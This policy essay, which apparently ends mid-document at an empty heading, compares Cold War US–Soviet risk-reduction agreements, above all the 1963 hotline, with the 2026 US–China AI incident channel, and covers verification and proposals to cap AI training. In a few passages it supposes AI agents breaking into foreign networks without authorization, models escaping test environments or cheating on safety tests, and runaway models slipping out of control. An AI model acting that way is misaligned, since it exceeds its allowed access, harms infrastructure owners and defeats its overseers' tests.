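# Cold War US–Soviet Risk-Reduction Agreements as Templates for US–China AI Accords

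## Risk-reduction agreements and the US–China AI channel

A risk-reduction agreement is an agreement between rival states to prevent war by accident, misreading or unauthorized action, without limiting what either side may build. The best-known examples date from the Cold War. Between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments, promised to report certain nuclear accidents to each other, and wrote rules for warships that meet at sea. In September 2026 the United States and China made similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI). They promised to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorization, though the two governments have published no common definition.

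Many proposals for the channel borrow from the Cold War agreements. How far this can work depends on what those agreements did, why Washington and Moscow signed them, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, which is not much.

### The September 2026 commitments

The dialogue dates back to President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Their trade teams then met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At those meetings, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, set up the AI dialogue and held its first session.

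The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the outcome at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, released the Chinese account a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text names a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text names a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promises "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In both texts, the dialogue's task is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

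"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. AI researchers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so the American wording can mislead readers about the channel's scope. Trump wrote that Xi liked the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Beijing's own text kept "AI". The next exchange was also due "by" November 2026 in the American version but "in" November in the Chinese one.

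Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary listed none of these items, and Xi's stated aim was broader. He told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report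 relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Neither side offered to slow down. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) recounts that, at a press conference the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards and also said, "Whoever wins SI wins". That combination is quite normal for a risk-reduction agreement, which tries to stop a race from going wrong without restricting it.

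### What the governments have not published

The public texts leave out the things an operator would need on the first day: which events trigger a message, who sends and receives it, and how fast the other side must answer. (Negotiators may have settled more than they released.)

It is unclear what kind of incident would trigger a message between the US and China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave very different answers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of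 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would include many events that hurt nobody, while Chan's would produce few messages, some of them after the damage. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, counts deliberate attacks using AI as a second class of incident. A government might readily warn of an attack by a criminal group but has little reason to announce its own.

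It is just as unclear who would operate the channel. Triolo envisions dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions. Sisson argues that word of an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. These would be different arrangements, and the September texts are compatible with either. The only guidance on speed is Bessent's word "swiftly". The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1988, when they agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead.

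It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met two days later with Bessent in the room, and the Chinese readout pledged greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. That meeting could count as the exchange, but neither government seems to have described it that way. Bessent reported one result, an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

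Neither government appears to have announced, by late November 2026, that the channel is open. In his speech, Bessent said the countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, and he gave no start date for the channel. It is therefore safest to describe the channel as promised. Its prospects also depend on trade, because the same two men lead the tariff talks and the AI dialogue. A dispute over tariffs or chip exports could stall both, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

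### The Cold War agreements

Eight US–Soviet arrangements supply most of the material for comparison. The table gives the date of signature and the main duty each one created.

| Date | Agreement | What it obliged the two sides to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline Agreement | Keep a direct communications link between the two governments for emergencies and deliver its messages promptly to the head of government |
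| 30 September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and notify the other side immediately of incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Stay out of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals, and refrain from simulated attacks on its ships |
| 26 May 1972 (charter 21 December) | Standing Consultative Commission | Meet at least twice a year to resolve questions about how each side was carrying out the nuclear agreements |
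| 29 May 1972 | Basic Principles of Relations | Do their utmost to avoid military confrontation, and show restraint toward each other |
| 22 June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | Refrain from threatening or using force against each other, and consult urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict arose |
| 15 September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Run a message center in each capital, with a dedicated fax link between them, for official notifications |
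| 12 June 1989 | Dangerous Military Activities Agreement | Keep forces operating near the other side's from straying into its territory or interfering harmfully with its command networks |

The eight are of different types. The Basic Principles are a declaration by two leaders, while the Standing Consultative Commission came out of a treaty that limited missile defenses, so it served arms limitation as well as risk reduction. Nearly thirty years after the Soviet Union dissolved, *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) listed the hotline, the agreement on incidents at sea, and the agreements of 1971, 1973, 1987 and 1989 as still in force. Remaining in force is weak evidence that an agreement works, because pilots and captains can still ignore it.

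The September 2026 promise looks vague compared with this list. The 1971 agreement names its triggers, which include unidentified objects on early-warning systems and unexplained incidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The 1987 agreement specifies where the centers must be and what equipment must connect them. The sentence on AI incidents includes no comparable details. A duty to tell the other side about trouble with one's own models is closer to the notices required in 1971 than to a phone line between presidents, though journalists call the AI channel a hotline. Someone drafting the channel's rules would do better to start with the 1971 agreement.

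### Accidental, inadvertent and unauthorized war

These agreements guard against wars that no government has decided to start. Writers on the subject usually distinguish three ways such a war could begin, though they draw the boundaries differently.

Accidental war begins with a fault in a machine or a procedure. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning system of NORAD, the US–Canadian air defense command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The alert ended after officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. If they had trusted the screens, the United States might have retaliated against a nonexistent attack.

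In an inadvertent war, the equipment works and people follow their orders, but one side reads the other's moves as preparation for an attack and acts first. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert in response. Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was, but either way, one side can mistake the other's routine drill for preparation for an attack.

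Unauthorized war starts when someone uses force without permission from national leaders. No such war has happened between nuclear powers, but smaller acts show the danger. In April 2014 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew low past the American destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea. President Vladimir Putin later said the decision had not been his and called it "hooliganism" by his commanders. He had reason to disown the flight, so his statement does not prove who ordered it. The 1972 rules on incidents at sea were already in force and told pilots to approach ships with the greatest caution.

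An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network can involve all three dangers at once. The break-in may result from a fault in training or testing, it may happen without official approval, and the target government may mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, was mainly concerned with the last of these. He argued that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message can help only if the recipient believes it, and a state that had launched a deliberate attack would send the same reassurance.

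### What it means to use an agreement as a template

People who call a Cold War agreement a template for AI may mean that negotiators should copy its text, that governments should copy the institution that carried it out, or that the conditions that led Washington and Moscow to sign have returned. One of these claims can be true even if the others are false.

The wording of a risk-reduction agreement is the easiest part to reuse. In 2014 the navies of 21 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It repeats several rules from the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, including those against simulated attacks and against shining lights onto another ship's bridge. But unlike that agreement, the code is not legally binding, and it does not apply to coastguards.

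An existing institution can also take on a new subject. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which is staffed around the clock, for messages about cyber incidents. This is probably the nearest thing to a precedent for an AI channel, since it used an old and trusted system to deal with a new technology. Saradzhyan lists the accompanying working group as suspended in the wake of the Ukraine crisis, while the centers remained in place.

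The conditions that led to the US–Soviet agreements cannot be written into a new one. Soviet and American diplomats signed the hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought their countries close to nuclear war. Most of the other agreements came during periods of easing tension, when the two arsenals were roughly comparable in strength. Whether the US and China can repeat the result depends largely on which of these circumstances made the agreements possible. If it was fear of a shared disaster, a few alarming AI incidents might be enough to bring Washington and Beijing to real commitments. If it was equality of strength, copying anything beyond the wording will be much harder while the American government believes it is ahead and the Chinese government hopes to catch up.

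## How risk reduction differs from arms limitation

An arms limitation agreement caps, reduces or bans weapons or capabilities. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Three months earlier they had agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and send each other messages, without limiting any weapons.

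*Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of agreement by purpose. Risk reduction aims to prevent unintended war, while arms control, the usual name for limits, aims to keep the balance of forces stable so that neither side races to build more or sees an advantage in a deliberate first strike. In practice the purposes overlap, since a ban on missiles that arrive within minutes also gives leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. The agreements are easier to tell apart by what they constrain. Arms limitation restricts what a state may have, while risk reduction governs what it must report and how its forces should behave. The 1972 rules for ships at sea, for instance, did not limit the size of either navy.

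### Why a cap needs checking and an accident report often does not

An example with invented numbers shows why arms limits need verification. Suppose two rivals agree to cap their missiles. A party that secretly builds more gains 8 if nobody notices, but loses 20 if it is caught, because the deal collapses and the other side starts building too. Keeping to the cap is worth 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 8(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 8 − 28*p* on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is below 8/28, or about 29%. A government that puts its chance of getting caught at one in five will therefore cheat, and its rival, which can make the same calculation, will not sign. Verification raises *p* by letting each side check on the other without relying on its word. A larger gain from cheating requires a higher chance of detection. If the secret missiles were worth 80, *p* would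 have to reach 80%.

Suppose a missile has exploded in its silo and the other side may have seen the flash. Reporting the accident causes embarrassment, counted here as a loss of 5. Silence causes no loss unless the rival mistakes the flash for the start of an attack and a war follows, which is a loss of 1,000. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected loss from silence is 1,000*q*, so reporting is better whenever *q* is above 0.5%. Inspections are unnecessary because a government that stays silent is itself exposed to the risk of war.

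By the same sum, a government has no selfish reason to report a humiliating fault that the other side would almost certainly never notice or misread, because *q* is close to zero. A serious failure inside a closed laboratory may well be such a fault. An incident channel that relies on self-interest would therefore mostly carry reports of events the other side might have seen anyway, and few of the hidden near misses that engineers could learn from.

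Governments would probably have less reason to report AI incidents. A report that a model had escaped its test environment could reveal how capable the model is and which safeguards failed, so the harm from disclosure might be 50 instead of 5. A misread break-in would also likely lead to something milder than nuclear war, such as a retaliatory hack or a canceled summit. If that loss were 100 instead of 1,000, a government would report only if it thought the chance of a misreading was above 50%. These thresholds assume that the rival believes the report. If the rival believed it only half the time, the threshold in the missile example would double to 1%.

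Some risk-reduction duties don't depend on this kind of calculation. A captain can see whether the other navy's ship is keeping its distance, and either government can test the hotline by sending a message. The Soviet Union could not check whether Washington was keeping its 1971 promise to maintain safeguards on its nuclear weapons, but it hardly needed to, since Washington wanted those safeguards for its own protection.

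### When inspection endangers the inspected side

If detection were the only problem, rivals could solve it by opening their bases to each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. These two political scientists model a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. The first state will keep to the deal only if

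$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda G$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret weapons program costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G* more than what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what the state risks losing by cheating. *S* is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and δ discounts the next round's payoffs. The state loses *S* if the program succeeds, because success reveals it, or if monitors detect it first, with probability τ. Solving for τ gives the lowest level of monitoring at which a deal can work, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

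There is also a limit to how much monitoring is safe. Inspectors who look for banned missiles will also notice where the air defenses are and which units are short of ammunition. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the monitoring side would gain more from using what it has learned, by attacking or by building the right weapons, than from keeping the deal. The inspected state knows this and refuses to open up that far. If the lowest useful level of monitoring is above the highest safe one, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. In the missile example, detection has to reach 29%. If satellites provide 10%, and inspectors can add only another 10 points before they endanger their hosts, the rivals will go on building.

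Distrust alone does not produce this result. In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, because they could add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, however strong the temptation.

Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain refused inspectors because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposure might have led France to stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

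The first Cold War limits on strategic missiles relied on satellites to count missiles in fixed silos, though disputes over compliance followed. The INF missiles were harder to count because their launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not give Soviet inspectors the same rights in American factories. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

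Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on American hopes of nuclear superiority. But the INF case fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well. The two governments had agreed on how many missiles to destroy but were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks.

### Model weights and data centers

An agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would probably face a severe form of this problem. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most dangerous when the restricted item resembles civilian goods and when other secrets lie close to it. Both are true of AI. The same chips can be used to train a model and to run it for customers, and a data center contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector can't carry away a missile.

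Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that a rival could use stolen model weights to close the gap easily. Concentrating AI development in a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder but leave the rival fewer targets to hit. They argue that a state might attack its rival's data centers if it expected the rival to reach superintelligence first. A list of sites for inspectors would then also serve as a list of targets. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, accepts that governments might have to disclose where their data centers are, but argues that if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips, the remaining worries would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed.

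Inspection would not be equally risky for both countries. Inspectors generally see more secrets in a closed society, and China has long objected to inspection. With model weights, though, the United States may have more to lose. Its strongest models are closed, while MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in a Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that almost all of China's models are open source, so anyone can already download them.

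Engineers have proposed something like the INF sensor for data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would produce verifiable records of what AI chips do. The data center could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short statement that it had followed the rules. The same records could make a government's report of an incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat on a safety test, easier to believe. They would reveal nothing about data centers without the devices, including secret ones.

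Most of the tools needed to verify a cap on AI training do not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A more thorough check, rerunning part of a declared training job on computers that both sides trust, is what they call "a tall order". They expected most methods to need years of research, though one version of a chip verification device might take less than two years to design and test. An AI incident channel could open without any of these tools, while a cap on training would need many of them.

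### The case for verified limits

Some researchers want a cap anyway, because they think the technology itself is the main danger. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods.

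DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues justify such strict limits by the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. They think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips from a narrow supply chain. They concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist.

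Katzke and Futerman make a strategic argument against racing to build superintelligence. They assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they reason that a race would therefore risk war, loss of control over the system and the end of democracy at home. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even weak verification could be enough. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. The argument therefore depends on governments believing that winning the race would be worse for them than mutual restraint, and few act as though they believe this.

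A cap on computation can be checked partly because it would also stop many useful models. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the interwar years could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and so avoided having to tell civilian trucks from army transport. None was willing to do so. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the same dilemma for dual-use technology in general, because states want to limit its military uses without losing its civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman argue, however, that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful when companies that aim to build superintelligence earn their money by selling earlier, less capable models.

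The terms would be hard to settle too. According to a work by Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Moscow rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing might suspect the same of a cap that Washington proposed while ahead in AI. The parties would also need to agree on how the limits could end. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits would end. It recommends a fixed term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw at four months' notice.

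### What the US–China talks should aim for

Most people who write about the current talks don't expect them to produce a cap. In 2026 they disagreed about how close to a cap an agreement should come.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, comes closest to wanting limits. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argued before the May summit that an effective agreement was out of reach for now and would be "impossible to verify". He would talk to Beijing about safety alone and tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks China would then see even modest constraints on American AI as worth negotiating for, and would comply because superior American models would detect any breach. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests, however, that China would have good reason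 to fear what else such capable models might see.

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, is less concerned with limiting models than with handling crises. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by outsiders. These red lines go beyond incident reporting. A government gains from stealing a model or hacking a power grid if nobody can prove it was responsible, so a red line against either, like a cap, would need some means of detection. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which draws on Triolo's work, expects a layered process over at least a year or two rather than a single arms-control treaty. The process would begin with narrow confidence-building measures on risks that both sides recognize, such as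 cyberattacks and biological misuse. One obstacle is that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire and Triolo both want too much. They want the talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts about how each country tests models and reduces risks, with no concessions traded. They adopt what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards without waiting for the other. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader already favored that policy, so they only had to negotiate when to announce it. McGuire considers the same statement a poor guide to harder agreements, because nuclear weapons are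 probably the only military area where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander overstate their disagreement with McGuire. They say he wants the dialogue to produce constraints on AI development, but he would postpone such constraints until export controls had widened the American lead. Both sides want the talks to cover only safety and leave out export controls.

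By November the governments had promised a channel. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel do not restrain either country's innovation, change the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side's actions easier for the other to read. This seems right. The September promises contained none of Triolo's red lines, but they went about as far as MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped when they suggested that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings in an emergency.

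Some American observers are wary even of risk reduction. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but advises against signing anything, because a productive dialogue can turn into binding constraints that hurt whichever side honors them. This objection is sound against a cap that nobody can verify, but much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which a government will often want to fulfill in its own interest.

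### The objection that the race goes on

People who fear the technology itself object that risk reduction leaves both sides free to keep building. A communication channel might stop Washington from mistaking a runaway Chinese model for an attack, but it would not prevent China from losing control of the model. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes loss of control more likely, because states under pressure move resources from controlling AI to making it more powerful. A working channel could even make the race look safe enough to continue.

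Sokov and colleagues reply from nuclear history that risk-reduction measures are interim steps, meant to hold until governments can return to more ambitious ones, and that they often improved the prospects of arms control. This reply is only partly convincing. The hotline opened in 1963, but the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came 24 years later, after what Coe and Vaynman call an "exorbitantly costly arms race". If AI is moving as fast as many of its developers claim, 24 years is too long to wait. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the effort to gain time to begin at the September meeting itself.

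An incident channel would not displace a cap, because no cap is available. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present, McGuire agrees, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready for the one they propose. Rejecting the channel would not bring a cap any closer, but a few years of honest incident reports might, if they persuaded both governments that the danger was real.

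Whether risk reduction can work without limits on AI depends on where the danger lies. Nuclear weapons do their damage when someone fires them, so Washington and Moscow could build thousands and still survive by avoiding a war. If the worst AI accidents also come from misreading and misuse, risk reduction alone could work for a long time. If a sufficiently capable system is dangerous as soon as someone builds it, as Scher and colleagues believe, risk reduction can help only by leading to limits before anyone does.

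## Direct lines between leaders: the 1963 hotline

The hotline is the oldest of the Cold War risk-reduction agreements and the one journalists most often compare with the AI channel. It gives the American and Soviet (now Russian) leaders a direct, permanent link for written messages in an emergency. Diplomats agreed on it within months because both governments had just seen how badly ordinary diplomacy worked in a nuclear crisis.

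### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further deliveries. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then bargained by letter. On 26 October Khrushchev proposed that his ships carry no more weapons to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade. A messenger delivered his letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the State Department's copy, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m., and the translated text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. If that last time is Washington's, seven hours behind Moscow's, delivery took about eleven and a half hours, including more than nine hours after the time on the embassy's telegram.

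By then it was past four in the morning in Moscow. The historian Serhii Plokhy, interviewed for the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, says that Khrushchev woke to find that no invasion had come, concluded that the Americans had backed down, and demanded more. His second message came only hours after Kennedy had received the first. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) recounts how Kennedy's advisers then had to guess at Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters.

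The fastest way to reach the other leader was to go public. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied to the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962), and the White House also released his answer to the press. But a public message commits a leader in front of allies and citizens who may dislike the concession. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a messenger from the telegraph company. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the man would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl".

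### The memorandum of June 1963

Before the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed better communication between heads of government in a draft treaty on general disarmament. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reports that the Soviet Union would not separate such measures from the rest of its disarmament program. In December, American diplomats proposed a set of small steps, including a direct link, that the two sides could take together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. The two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and the equipment went into service on 30 August. Fear made the agreement urgent, but it also helped that the two sides did not have to settle their dispute over disarmament first.

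The memorandum is only a few sentences long. It provides for a link "in time of emergency" and makes each government responsible for keeping its own end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. It does not define an emergency or oblige anyone to send or answer a message. The Americans had argued for some of this vagueness. In their December paper they gave the example of a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, and saw no need to list every other case in advance. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, suspect that the loose wording was also a compromise, because governments worried that a hotline might weaken deterrence.

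### How the link worked

The link carried only text, although it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. The memorandum's annex, available in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), lists a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. It also lists a radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, which carried the operators' service messages and took over the main traffic if the cable failed. The cable failed several times, once because a Finnish farmer cut it with a bulldozer, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines.

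Each leader sent messages in his own language, and the receiving side translated them. The Soviet Union therefore supplied Washington with four sets of teleprinter equipment for Russian, and the United States sent Moscow four sets for English. Translators could still make mistakes, but they could check the sender's exact words. Written messages also gave the recipient time to think before answering.

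Both ends encrypted their messages with a cipher machine from a Norwegian company that used keys on punched paper tape, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). Teleprinters represent each letter as five binary digits, which paper tape records as holes or blanks. The machine compared each digit of the letter with a random digit from the key tape and sent 0 if they matched and 1 if they differed. For example, if the letter is 11000 and the key is 01101, the machine sends 10101. The receiving machine, with an identical tape, compares 10101 with 01101 in the same way and gets back 11000. An eavesdropper without the tape learns nothing about the text, provided that the key is truly random and never reused.

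The Soviet Union prepared the encryption tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in Washington, and the United States did the same in Moscow. A stamp on the side of each roll revealed tampering, because nobody could rewind the paper at the same tension. Neither government had to reveal its own ciphers to the other, so the hotline avoided the kind of exposure that makes weapons inspections hard to agree on.

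Operators also tested the line, though public evidence about the tests is poor. Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, a popular account with no named author, mentions hourly tests in which Americans typically sent passages of Shakespeare. If that is right, operators would normally have found a fault within about an hour, rather than in the middle of a crisis.

The two governments have replaced the equipment several times. In September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites, with several terminals in each country. Those circuits began working only in January 1978, according to *Hotline* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The radio circuit then closed, and the telegraph cable remained as a backup.

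In May 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline, since they were much faster than teleprinters and could send maps and charts. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984) lists four rounds of talks between August 1983 and July 1984. The talks continued despite the Able Archer alert, which came between the first and second rounds. Fax service began in 1986. Since January 2008, a computer network has carried the messages by e-mail.

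According to Miller, the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the hotline could not keep Washington and Moscow connected through a nuclear exchange. The American terminal is in the Pentagon, which an attacker would probably hit early, and no upgrade seems to have fixed this weakness.

### What the known uses show

The first official use of the link followed Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Its first use in a military crisis came in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbors and Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first, urging President Lyndon Johnson to help end the fighting. Johnson used the line to explain that American naval movements in the Mediterranean did not threaten Soviet interests. The two sides sent twenty messages in all, which the US government has since declassified.

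Some of the hotline messages during the 1967 Six-Day War were threats. On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was "not borne out", and he warned of a clash and a "grave catastrophe" unless the war stopped within hours. Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, at least partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment.

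Later administrations also used the line to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message that he said was meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) nonetheless credits the line with helping to prevent direct war between the two powers. It reports that they used the line dozens of times and quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises".

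The 1967 messages are the best evidence available. They show that the equipment worked under pressure and that both leaders chose to use it, although nothing obliged them to, but nobody can say whether a war would have happened without it. The evidence for other years is thinner. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, so the public record depends on what officials released and on politicians' memoirs, which probably favor tough messages over dull clarifications. Ball also pointed out that two of the line's official purposes, controlling escalation and ending a war, had never been tested in practice.

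These crises all grew out of wars or invasions that both governments already knew about. Proposals for an AI hotline rely mainly on cases where one side must explain a technical fault to the other, and the public record of the leaders' line offers no clear precedent for that.

### Lines between Washington and Beijing

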